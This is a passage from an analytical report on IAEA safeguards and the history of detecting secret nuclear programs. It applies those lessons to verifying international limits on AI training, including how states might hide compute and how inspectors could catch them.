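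The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access". They can visit any place on a declared nuclear site, and other places if the agency has a question about the state's declarations. They usually have to give 24 hours' notice, and during the visit they can look around, measure radiation and take environmental samples. Inspectors may not check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so visits are selective. A state may also hide commercial or military secrets unrelated to the agency's question, provided the inspectors can still answer it. Sampling across a whole region, which might detect a plant at an unknown location, needs separate approval from the board.

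According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), the protocol is meant to let the agency give assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones. Baker stresses that asking for access under the protocol is politically easier than demanding a special inspection because it is less of an accusation, so inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often.

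### From accounts to a judgment about a country

Wider declarations are useful only if somebody compares them with other evidence. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information that the agency's analysts use: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other sources such as satellite images, trade data, publications and intelligence from other governments. Some states also voluntarily report exports of uranium ore concentrate, or send trade data more often than required. Analysts can compare an exporter's figures with what the buyer has declared.

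To monitor open sources, the agency built a database that searches the web for a list of nuclear terms and adds new items twice a day. Software labels each item by country, facility and stage of nuclear work, and ranks it by likely relevance. Analysts then check the labels and remove useless items. Each analyst covers a set of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day on this.

Inspectors can find signs of unreported work in published papers. In 2004, articles by Egyptian nuclear scientists led the agency to suspect that Egypt had done uranium experiments without reporting them. Egypt then acknowledged that it had. The experiments were small, and the agency did not conclude that Egypt was trying to build a bomb.

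To decide where to look, analysts work out how each state could obtain enough material for a bomb. A state might divert declared material, misuse a declared plant or build a secret one. Analysts estimate whether each route would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. The quickest routes and those that involve the most dangerous material get the most attention. A team assigned to the country then chooses the inspections and other checks, and several levels of management review the plan. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

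The agency reports its findings once a year. For a state without the protocol, it normally says only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the state has the protocol and the evaluation is complete, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The agency is then asserting that the state has no secret material. Inspectors can't observe that absence directly, so the agency has to judge that it looked thoroughly enough that it would probably have seen signs of any secret work, and that it saw none.

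### What five sources are worth

Combining sources can greatly improve the chance of finding a secret program. If n sources are independent and source i has a chance pᵢ of detecting it, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If declarations, trade data, satellite images, open sources and foreign intelligence each had an independent 30 percent chance of revealing a hidden weapons program, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be about 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83).

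False alarms add up in the same way. If each source has a 5 percent chance of wrongly suggesting a secret program in an innocent state, five sources will produce at least one false alarm 23 percent of the time. Analysts can wait until two sources agree, but then they miss more real programs.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Secret program detected | Innocent state accused |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five sources | 83% | 23% |
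| At least two of five sources | 47% | 2% |

These invented figures depend on the sources being independent, but a competent security service can make those sources fail together. The same officers can schedule outdoor work around satellite passes, buy through front companies, stop scientists from publishing and watch anyone who might defect.

Suppose the service has a 60 percent chance of hiding the program from all five sources at once. If it fails, each source has a 75 percent chance of detecting the program. Each source still has a 30 percent chance overall (0.4 × 0.75), but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.4 × (1 − 0.25⁵), or about 40 percent. Adding four more sources raises the chance of detection by 10 percentage points instead of 53.

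Sources can also fail together even when the state does nothing to cause it. Analysts often order satellite images of a place because a foreign government has told them about it, so without the tip they don't get the images either. The most valuable additional source is therefore one that the security service doesn't control, such as a foreign supplier's invoices or uranium dust left behind years ago.

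### What the reforms achieved

By 30 June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), so the total is at least 146. The statement says the agency had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both the protocol and a full inspection agreement.

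Ukraine is not among the 75 states because the war keeps inspectors from some of its declared material. The agency found nothing suspicious in Ukraine, so a state's lack of a broader conclusion is not evidence of cheating.

In mid-2025, 47 states had an inspection agreement but no protocol. The agency drew no conclusion about 13 states with an old form of agreement for countries that have little or no nuclear material. That form excused them from sending an initial list of their material and suspended the agency's right to check.

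The clearest early find under the protocol was in South Korea, where it took effect in February 2004. That August, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, the government disclosed that its scientists had secretly used lasers to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier, some of it to 77 percent. The amount was far too small for a weapon, and the government might have said nothing if the protocol didn't cover this kind of research.

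In Iran, inspectors used the protocol to follow up intelligence, much of it from the archive Israel had stolen, and found the uranium particles at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan.

Baker found no known major failure of the system in states with both a full agreement and the protocol, but he notes that few serious violations are known to have been attempted, so the system has rarely been tested. Any violation that went undetected would also be missing from the record. The protocol is voluntary, and a government planning a secret program has a good reason to refuse it.

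### Objections to judging states as a whole

Some governments object to the protocol's growing status. Brazil opposes making the voluntary protocol the standard for inspections, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website. South Africa also regards the protocol as voluntary but wants every state to adopt it.

The methods for judging a whole state have drawn stronger criticism. From 2012, Russia led a group of governments that asked how the agency would decide to treat one country differently from another. They feared that the agency would give too much weight to Western intelligence and inspect unpopular governments more harshly. A judgment about a whole country leaves more room for bias than a count of declared uranium, which is much the same test for every state.

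The IAEA replied in 2014 with a long document explaining the method, and has since tried to make it more uniform. In its 2025 report, the agency says that the latest version applies common standards to every state it covers and doesn't change anyone's legal rights. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, helped define a model secret plant so that analysts would estimate building times consistently. The agency also consults each state about its own plan. For almost all states, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell under the new method.

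This answers the charge of unequal treatment well, because the standards depend on a country's technical abilities and legal agreements. It answers the charge of secrecy less well, because outsiders can't see most of the evidence about a country, and common standards don't show whether a particular piece of foreign intelligence was sound. Iran's mission in Vienna told the board in mid-2026 that political pressure from certain countries had kept the agency from being impartial. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), usually a harsh critic of Iran, complained the same month that the agency's report on Iran gave much less detail about the enriched uranium than Grossi had given in interviews.

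### Iran leaves the protocol

Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until early 2006, and again from January 2016 under the nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying the protocol on the 23rd, according to ABC 17 News. A state that has ratified the protocol can't legally drop it so easily, though it can leave the NPT altogether on three months' notice.

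Inspectors could still measure the uranium at Iran's declared plants, but they lost complementary access and the additional monitoring that came with the deal, including checks on workshops that made centrifuge parts. By June 2025, the agency had gone more than four years without knowing how many centrifuges Iran was making. This is one reason outsiders find it hard to say what a hidden plant could contain.

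Iran went further after the attacks of June 2025. On 2 July, its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, including the ordinary inspections that the NPT requires. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi (2025) answered that the inspection agreement remained in force regardless of national law.

Iran and the IAEA reached a compromise in Cairo on 9 September 2025 that set procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared sites. By 19 November inspectors had returned to many facilities that the attacks had not damaged, according to the IAEA (2025). The next day the agency's board voted 19 to 3 to demand that Iran promptly account for its enriched uranium and let inspectors check it, Radio Farda reports. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day, according to the agency's November 2026 report, as published by the Iranian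 news site Tabnak. When the second war began in February 2026, the agency stopped its inspections again.

Iran argues that its inspection agreement contains no rules for wartime, and that the agency has failed to condemn attacks on sites under its supervision. The bombing did make normal inspections impossible for a time. But according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that the agreement provides for special reports, which Iran had not sent. Iran could account for its uranium in writing without letting anyone into a damaged building. The four countries added that Iran allowed visits when it suited Iran, as at the Bushehr power station.

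An interim peace accord in June 2026 did not settle whether inspectors could return. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Grossi said the accord required inspections, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow them. Grossi said returning inspectors would first check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any uranium was missing. Intact seals would be good evidence that the uranium behind them had not been removed, but inspectors would still have to find out what Iran had built since 2021 in the workshops they could no longer visit.

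## How often intelligence agencies found secret nuclear programs

The IAEA changed its methods largely because it had missed Iraq's program. A single failure is a poor guide to how well outsiders usually detect such programs, so it helps to compare Iraq with other countries that worked on a bomb in secret.

The table covers 13 real programs and the one that American agencies wrongly reported in 2002. "First detection" is when outsiders had specific evidence of the work, not just a general suspicion. A late estimate means outsiders knew about a program but thought it was further from a bomb than it was. All dates are approximate.

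| Program | Start | First detection | Lag in years | First strong lead | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1943 | 1945–46 | 2–3 | Defectors and informants | Late estimate |
| China | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Spy-plane photographs | Late estimate |
| Israel | 1957 | 1960 | 3 | Diplomats and visitors | Late estimate |
| India | 1972 | 1974 | 2 | The test explosion | Miss |
| South Africa | 1974 | 1977 | 3 | Soviet satellite | Late estimate |
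| Pakistan | 1972 | 1975–78 | 3–6 | Purchases in Europe | Late estimate |
| Taiwan | Mid-1960s | 1966 | 1 or less | Diplomats' contacts | None clear |
| South Korea | 1971 | 1974–75 | 3–4 | Purchases from France | Miss until 1974 |
| Iraq before 1991 | 1981–82 | 1991 | 9–10 | Defector, then inspectors | Miss |
| Iraq in 2002 | No program | – | – | Aluminium tubes | False alarm |
| North Korea | 1980 | 1982 (reactor), 1989 (weapons aim) | 2–9 | Satellite images | Late estimate |
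| Libya | 1995 | 2000 | 5 | Sources in a supply network | Miss until 2000 |
| Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs from inside the building | Miss until 2007 |
| Iran | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | Exile group | Miss until 2002 |

The median lag is about three years using the lowest figure in each row, and about five using the highest. Outsiders found 12 of the 13 real programs before the country had a bomb. The exception was India, whose work on an explosive device became clear to outsiders only when it tested one in May 1974.

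### Where the first leads came from

Human sources provided the first strong lead in five of the 13 cases. In 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Canada, defected with papers showing that Soviet spies were collecting atomic secrets. In 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites, including a large enrichment plant at Natanz.

Intelligence agencies found three more programs through their foreign purchases. Libya, for example, bought centrifuges from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and American and British intelligence had sources inside the network. Aerial or satellite photographs revealed another three programs. For example, a Soviet satellite photographed South Africa's test site in the Kalahari Desert, and the Soviet Union told the United States about it.

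None of the first leads came from a routine IAEA inspection, but inspections may still have helped intelligence agencies. Alex Bollfrass, who compared American, British and German estimates from the Cold War, wrote on the political science website Good Authority that intelligence about a nuclear program tended to be better where the IAEA's inspections were stricter. Baker concludes that the IAEA, in turn, could probably not replace the agencies' tips when looking for undeclared sites.

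Bollfrass also found that agencies were usually less accurate about programs that imported a lot, even though imports leave records abroad. This may be because a purchase can show that a country wants equipment without showing how well its engineers can use it. British and American intelligence watched Khan buy equipment and still underestimated Pakistan's progress.

### What lengthened the lag

Iraq avoided detection for years by choosing a route to the bomb that analysts did not expect. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium. In 1983 the CIA reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq" and thought that Iraq could build a bomb by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier provided a large reactor. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) gives this assumption as one reason the United States underestimated Iraq.

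Enrichment with centrifuges also leaves fewer detectable signs than a reactor. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer, who found that most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected. Syria did build a reactor, but hid its shape inside a plain, square building.

Argentina began a secret project to build an enrichment plant in 1978 and kept it hidden by telling only about a dozen people in the country all the details. According to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (2021), Bollfrass's study of intelligence on India and Argentina, an American attaché saw something in satellite images and asked to visit. A former Argentine official said that the Argentines camouflaged everything and staged a false tour, and that the attaché lost his post over it. Argentina announced the plant in 1983. The CIA wrote in 1985 that it had known about the plant since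 1981, but its earlier assessments had not mentioned it.

### Existence, progress and intention

Argentina is missing from the table because historians disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb, and Bollfrass thinks it probably did not. American analysts missed its plant but judged its intentions well, writing in 1982 that nuclear weapons would probably not be worth the effort for Argentina.

American officials knew that the Soviet Union wanted a bomb but underestimated how soon it would have one. Intelligence agencies thought the most likely date was 1953, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, predicted it would take 20 years, and President Harry Truman thought it would never happen. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. According to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton argues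 that American intelligence had done better against Nazi Germany because Groves controlled the whole effort.

US intelligence spotted a reactor under construction in North Korea in 1982, two years after work began. In 1984 it realised that the reactor was larger than it had thought and well suited to making plutonium. It became convinced that North Korea was pursuing weapons only in 1989, nine years after work on the reactor began.

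Foreign intelligence agencies knew about India's nuclear capabilities but found its plans hard to predict. In 1969 British analysts predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. It tested a nuclear device five years and four months later. In August 1972 American agencies put the chance of a test in the next several years at about even, and correctly expected India to call it peaceful.

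Even spies who could find a device could not have answered every question about India, because its leaders changed their minds and put off decisions. India authorised work on nuclear explosives in 1964, stopped it the same year, resumed it in 1972 and decided to build an arsenal only in 1989, so before then there was no such decision for analysts to discover.

### Why the studies disagree

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount made the best-known attempt to score American intelligence on nuclear programs. They judged whether dozens of declassified US assessments of 16 countries' weapons programs were correct, too high or too low about a program's current or future progress. An early version of their work, *Misunderestimation* (2006), found that the United States had overestimated programs much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. It attributed this mainly to policy-related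 causes, and less to culture and the way agencies were organised.

Miller later used their data but kept only assessments of countries that, by a separate coding, were pursuing weapons. That left 60 assessments of 15 countries. He reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| | Too low | Too high | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor running or under construction | 4 | 13 | 10 | 27 |
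| No power reactor | 17 | 5 | 11 | 33 |
| All | 21 | 18 | 21 | 60 |

Overestimates do not dominate this sample. This may be partly because Miller's rule excludes warnings about countries that were not seeking a bomb, and every such warning is an overestimate.

Miller argues that power reactors attract attention from foreign intelligence, so a hidden weapons program is harder to miss. The low number of underestimates for countries with reactors supports him. But assessments of these countries were correct only slightly more often, 37 percent of the time compared with 33 percent for countries without reactors. The main difference was that errors were more often overestimates, as if analysts were quicker to raise an alarm about countries with reactors. The evidence is also limited, because many assessments concern the same few countries and governments choose which documents to declassify.

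Bollfrass reached a much more favourable result. He calculated that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong in half of theirs. Among the errors since the 1960s, he counted ten underestimates for every overestimate. The 2002 overestimate of Iraq's program was therefore unusual in his data.

The choice of cases can change such a score a great deal. Analysts get many easy answers right when a study includes many countries with no interest in a bomb. If it covers only countries that were trying to build one, the questions are harder, such as how soon they would succeed.

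Miller (2021) shows the effect of including more countries. He examined nearly 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries, including Denmark, Portugal and Albania, intended to build nuclear weapons. Almost 80 percent of those he could test were correct. He could not test about a fifth of the original assessments because they used words such as "might" or "possibly".

The same assessments also improved quickly. According to the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, analysts were right 39 percent of the time in 1957 and 92 percent in 1960. In 1957 and 1958 they often predicted weapons programs that never came, for example in Canada and Belgium, and only 6 of the 14 outcomes they treated as certain occurred. From 1960 to 1966, 29 of 31 did. Miller credits the improvement to learning from early mistakes. Spy satellites are a less likely explanation,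 since they were not aimed at the allied countries where the forecasts improved most.

Accurate assessments of a country's intentions did not guarantee early detection. Nine of the 11 testable assessments of Israel were correct, yet the United States found Israel's program so late that officials formally reviewed the failure in January 1961. They recommended collecting more intelligence, sharing it better and paying more attention to countries' political motives.

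### How encouraging the record is

Baker's 2023 review examines verification systems instead of intelligence estimates. It covers three kinds of nuclear agreement: bans on acquiring weapons, US-Russian limits on existing arsenals, and bans on testing. For each, he checked whether the system had missed any serious violation that later came to light. He found no known major failure in the strongest system for each kind of agreement, including the Additional Protocol for bans on acquiring weapons.

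Weaker systems did worse. Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons as members of the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Under its standard agreements, the IAEA missed secret facilities in four of these countries, as well as research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. North Korea was the exception, because inspectors caught its false declaration.

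Baker also writes that no state has tried to divert a significant amount of nuclear material from a site under these agreements. Iraq's 1990 crash program is hard to reconcile with this claim because it relied on inspected fuel. But Iraq's main effort was at undeclared plants, which supports Baker's broader point that states that cheat have preferred to avoid inspected sites.

Like the protocol, the other two systems have had few known cases to detect. The global network of sensors built to detect nuclear explosions picked up all six North Korean nuclear tests. Baker found only one allegation of a serious secret violation of the US-Russian treaties with extensive inspections, an American charge that Russia had developed a banned missile. A perfect record over a few cases is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that catches only half of all violations would catch three out of three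 one time in eight.

Any programs that remain undiscovered would make this record worse. Baker argues that few undiscovered programs have probably produced a bomb, because a state that builds one usually wants others to know, for deterrence or prestige. Israel and South Africa were exceptions. New governments also tend to reveal what earlier ones hid. This argument is weaker for a program that a state dropped early, because the state would have no bomb to announce and little reason to disclose the program. If seven more states had started programs and quietly abandoned them, outsiders would have found 13 of 20 rather than 13 of 13.

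The lags also depend on disputed start dates. India's would be ten years counting from its explosives work in 1964, and 26 counting from 1948, when it set up a nuclear commission with a covert interest in weapons. Iran's is 17 years counting from its first centrifuge work, but only about two counting from the start of construction at Natanz. A program with a long research phase will look well hidden even if outsiders find its first large plant quickly.

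Early detection often failed to prevent a bomb. Of the 12 countries that outsiders caught in time, six built one anyway: the Soviet Union, China, Israel, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The United States first spotted North Korea's reactor ten years before the country came under serious international pressure in 1992. By then, according to the IAEA's analysis, North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

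Taiwan and South Korea, which both depended on the United States for protection and nuclear fuel, stopped their programs in the late 1970s. According to Miller, most Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting said they had to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon supply half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan later resumed some of the work. The program ended permanently after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States in January 1988 and the American government again demanded that Taiwan stop.

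## Which techniques could hide AI training, and what would expose them

No treaty limits AI training, so there are no past cases of states breaking such a limit or being caught. Any judgment about how a state would hide training rests on analogy with weapons programs and on a few verification studies, nearly all published since 2024.

At the end of 2026 the United States and China were not negotiating a limit on AI. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, their governments agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. Experts expect a system for reporting incidents but no comprehensive rules, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The leaders met again in China in November, and the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made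 with AI. No written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. An opinion column in The Indian Express, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, blames the AI race, in which neither country will hold back for fear of the other. Reliable verification could ease that fear, but it would not remove the wish to be ahead.

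### What a large training run needs

Developers train a model by running data through it on thousands of specialised chips and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They measure the size of the job in arithmetic operations. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 percent of that speed. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they do

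100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). The chips draw about 70 megawatts, and other server and network equipment draws the rest. Iraq's substation for the calutrons at Tarmiya also had a capacity of about 150 megawatts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks frontier AI data centers, put the largest one operating in September 2026 at about 946 megawatts, more than six times as much.

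Nearly all of this power turns into heat. A cooling plant has to pump about 3.6 tonnes of water a second to carry away 150 megawatts if the water warms by 10°C.

The chips also constantly exchange results through a dense network that often breaks down. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Many common repairs, such as unplugging a cable and plugging it back in, need a technician on site.

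A state also depends on suppliers and skilled staff. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three companies make the fast memory the chips use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted the people whom developers publicly credited for their models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out builders, maintenance workers and suppliers' employees. A secret project could use fewer people, and AI systems may take over some of the engineering.

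### How the signatures shrink

Now suppose the state splits its 100,000 chips equally among ten sites, and training methods become three times more efficient each year. After two years, training a model of the same ability would take a ninth of the operations, which about 11,000 chips could perform in the same 100 days. The last column of the table follows the analysis of cooling equipment in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

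| Case | Chips per site | Power per site | What is visible from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 100,000 | 150 MW | A very large cooling plant |
| Ten sites | 10,000 | 15 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on a small building |
| One site, two years later | 11,000 | 17 MW | Much the same |
| Ten sites, two years later | 1,100 | 1.7 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |

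Satellites can probably pick out sites that make either change alone, but probably not sites that make both. Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for detection at about 10 megawatts, citing an image classifier that found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and they acknowledge that their threshold depends on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. The analysis also assumes that nobody is hiding the site, so a state that tried to could hide a larger one.

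Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A training cluster draws power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories do the same. Only about 335 to 1,325 known data centers worldwide draw 10 megawatts or more, few enough to check. A site drawing a tenth of a megawatt, enough for about 100 chips, is one among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

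The size of the smallest violation also depends on where the limit is. Among the main proposals, the lowest threshold for a ban is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. At the speeds in the example, a violator would need only about 290 chips for 100 days, and less than half a megawatt of power, to reach the MIRI limit. Other proposals would ban only runs that reach 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times more.

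A low limit leaves a wider safety margin, but inspectors then have to find sites too small to recognise from outside. To address this, MIRI's draft would require any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to be in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s running continuously would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

### The techniques compared

| Technique | Closest weapons precedent | What differs for AI | What could expose it |
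|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian cover | Al Hakam | The same chips do permitted and banned work | Inspections, workload checks, staff |
| Dispersal | Iraq's nuclear sites | Cables replace most of the trucks | Chip accounting, staff |
| Burial | Fordow | Much more power and heat | Construction, power supply, cooling |
| Diverted chips | Iraq's shell companies | Very few companies make the chips | Production and supplier records |
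| False declarations | Iraq's growth media | Inspectors can repeat some of the work | Re-running work, power sensors |
| Deletion before inspection | Baghdad's Irrigation Ministry | No particles remain, and copies are easy to keep | Records already in inspectors' hands, whistleblowers |

### An ordinary data center

A data center could serve paying customers as cover for training a banned model, much as Iraq disguised Al Hakam as an animal feed plant. Inspectors at Al Hakam noticed a dryer that was unsuited to making feed. A data center might contain no such telltale equipment, because the chips that train a model can also answer customers' questions. AI computing therefore seems to belong in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", where states refuse the inspections needed to verify an agreement.

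Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose making data centers that train AI models physically different from those that only run them. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer questions. A treaty could therefore require data centers to divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers but not the data that a large training run needs. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Space rockets became easier to tell from missiles once the two used different launch sites, and this rule would be meant to create a similar difference between data centers.

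A state could also disguise the whole data center as a warehouse or factory. Teague and colleagues consider this one of the easier routes because deliveries and staff would look unremarkable. Inspectors would then look for power use and cooling that didn't suit the supposed business. The Al Shifa case showed that a single suspicious sign is weak evidence when many innocent buildings share it, so inspectors would also want evidence of chip purchases or a witness.

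### Dispersed and buried clusters

A state that spread its chips across many sites would hope to hide most of the sites, as Iraq did before the Gulf War. It would also avoid one of Iraq's problems, because data travels between sites through cables rather than in convoys that satellites can photograph. But the sites would have to exchange a lot of data for months, and an inspector who found one site could ask where its connections led.

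Experts are unsure how well distributed training will work at the largest scale. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume it will lose little efficiency, because they want a verification system that would work even in that case. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of around 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centers. Baker and colleagues think satellite images and inspections of suspect sites would work poorly against this method. Chip records and whistleblowers would not have this problem, because they do not depend on the size of each building. Using more sites may also create more witnesses, since each site needs its own builders and technicians.

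Burial suits AI less well than it suited Fordow's centrifuges, which used little electricity. A buried cluster of 100,000 chips would need as much power as Tarmiya could draw, and would have to release its heat at the surface. Digging would also leave spoil, as it does for any tunnel. After the ninefold efficiency gain, the cluster would need about 17 megawatts, which a mine or factory could plausibly use, and its heat would be easier to explain.

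Teague and colleagues examined whether a cluster could be hidden on the seabed. They concluded that it is possible but harder than building one underground or in disguise, mainly because the cluster would need constant repairs. Outsiders would have their best chance of detecting it during construction and maintenance, because only about 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and fewer can lay power cables of the necessary size. Once the cluster was running, it would be much harder to detect.

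Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site at the upper end would be hard to hide. They admit that researchers have studied active concealment very little.

### Diverted chips

A state with a secret site still needs chips to put in it. AI chips are small and valuable enough to move through shell companies, as Iraq did with its purchases. Iraq could also use home-made calutrons, but states have no such substitute for leading AI chips, because a factory that can make them is at present too large and complicated to build in secret. Governments that controlled the few existing suppliers could record every new chip as it left the factory.

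The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be the upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, though most of those chips are probably in ordinary businesses.

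Chip smuggling is the closest thing to real evidence about diversion. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and buyers have evaded the rules through intermediaries in other countries. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is more chips than the example cluster contains, and the lowest would fill one of the cluster's ten sites.

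This evidence could overstate or understate how easily a government could secretly acquire chips under a treaty. Smugglers sold to many buyers, so the total does not show that anyone assembled 100,000 chips in one secret project. Export controls are also a weaker barrier than a treaty with a chip register and inspections would be. But the exporting country's government wanted to stop the smugglers, while a government that broke a treaty could use its own customs service and police to protect the shipments. The estimate's wide range mainly shows how little outsiders know about where chips go after a sale. VOA reports that the US has since licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which could reduce demand for smuggled chips.

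A chip register would be easier to check than a store of plutonium. Inspectors count chips one by one, which avoids the 1 percent measurement error of a plutonium plant. They also don't have to count every chip, and Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples from the factory until the chips are destroyed. Suppose a register lists all 20.2 million chips and a state has secretly moved some of them. The table uses the IAEA's sampling formula to show how many chips inspectors must ask to see for a 90 percent chance of choosing at least one that is missing.

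| Missing chips | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 470 |
| 11,000 | About 4,200 |
| 290 | About 160,000 |

The calculation assumes that inspectors choose at random from the whole register, that nobody can fake a chip's identity, and that honest owners lose very few chips. It does not cover chips that never entered the register. Even so, an inspectorate could carry out the checks in the first two rows. The last row shows how much harder MIRI's low limit would be to enforce by sampling alone.

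Chips could also report where they are. A server at a known place sends a signal, the chip signs a reply with a secret digital key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. According to Scher and Thiergart, the main weakness is that someone could extract the key and make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They think existing chips probably lack the security this method needs.

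### False declarations about declared chips

A state could instead declare all its chips and lie about what they were doing, as Iraq lied about its growth media. To check for this, inspectors could adapt UNSCOM's material balance to computing time. They would add up the days of work the declared chips could have done, subtract the work the owner can show was real, and see whether the remainder is large enough for a banned training run.

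The banned run in the example takes 10 million chip-days (100,000 chips for 100 days). If a country declares a million chips, they can do 100 million chip-days of work in the same period. The run would use 10 percent of that capacity, and inspectors should notice a gap of that size. After the ninefold efficiency gain, the run takes only 1.1 million chip-days, or about 1.1 percent of capacity, and inspectors could easily miss it if their measurements are off by 1 percent.

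Baker and colleagues describe several ways to measure what the chips are doing. Power meters on the chips can show whether they were busier than the owner says. Devices on the network cables can record a random sample of the data passing between chips. Security features inside the chips could keep a signed record of each job. This record would be the most precise of the three, but inspectors would have to trust equipment that the suspect state owns and may have helped to make.

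A dishonest owner can also invent work to fill the gap, as UNSCOM suspected Iraq of doing with its production figures. Inspectors could test for this by repeating some of the work. The owner would hand over the code, the data and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors would then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches on chips they trust and compare the results. Weapons inspectors could not repeat a batch of anthrax that Iraq claimed to have made in 1990, so AI is easier to verify in this respect. A state might still construct records that pass the test without having done the work, and researchers are still developing ways to catch this.

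The owner would hand over some of its most valuable secrets. To protect them, Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both sides would build, inspect and guard together. While the owner's chips run, the owner gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the data. The string does not reveal the data, but changing the data would change the string. Later the owner sends the data to the shared center, whose computers confirm that it matches the string and test whether the work was allowed, and only the result leaves the building. Nobody has yet built a data center for this purpose.

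### Deletion before inspectors arrive

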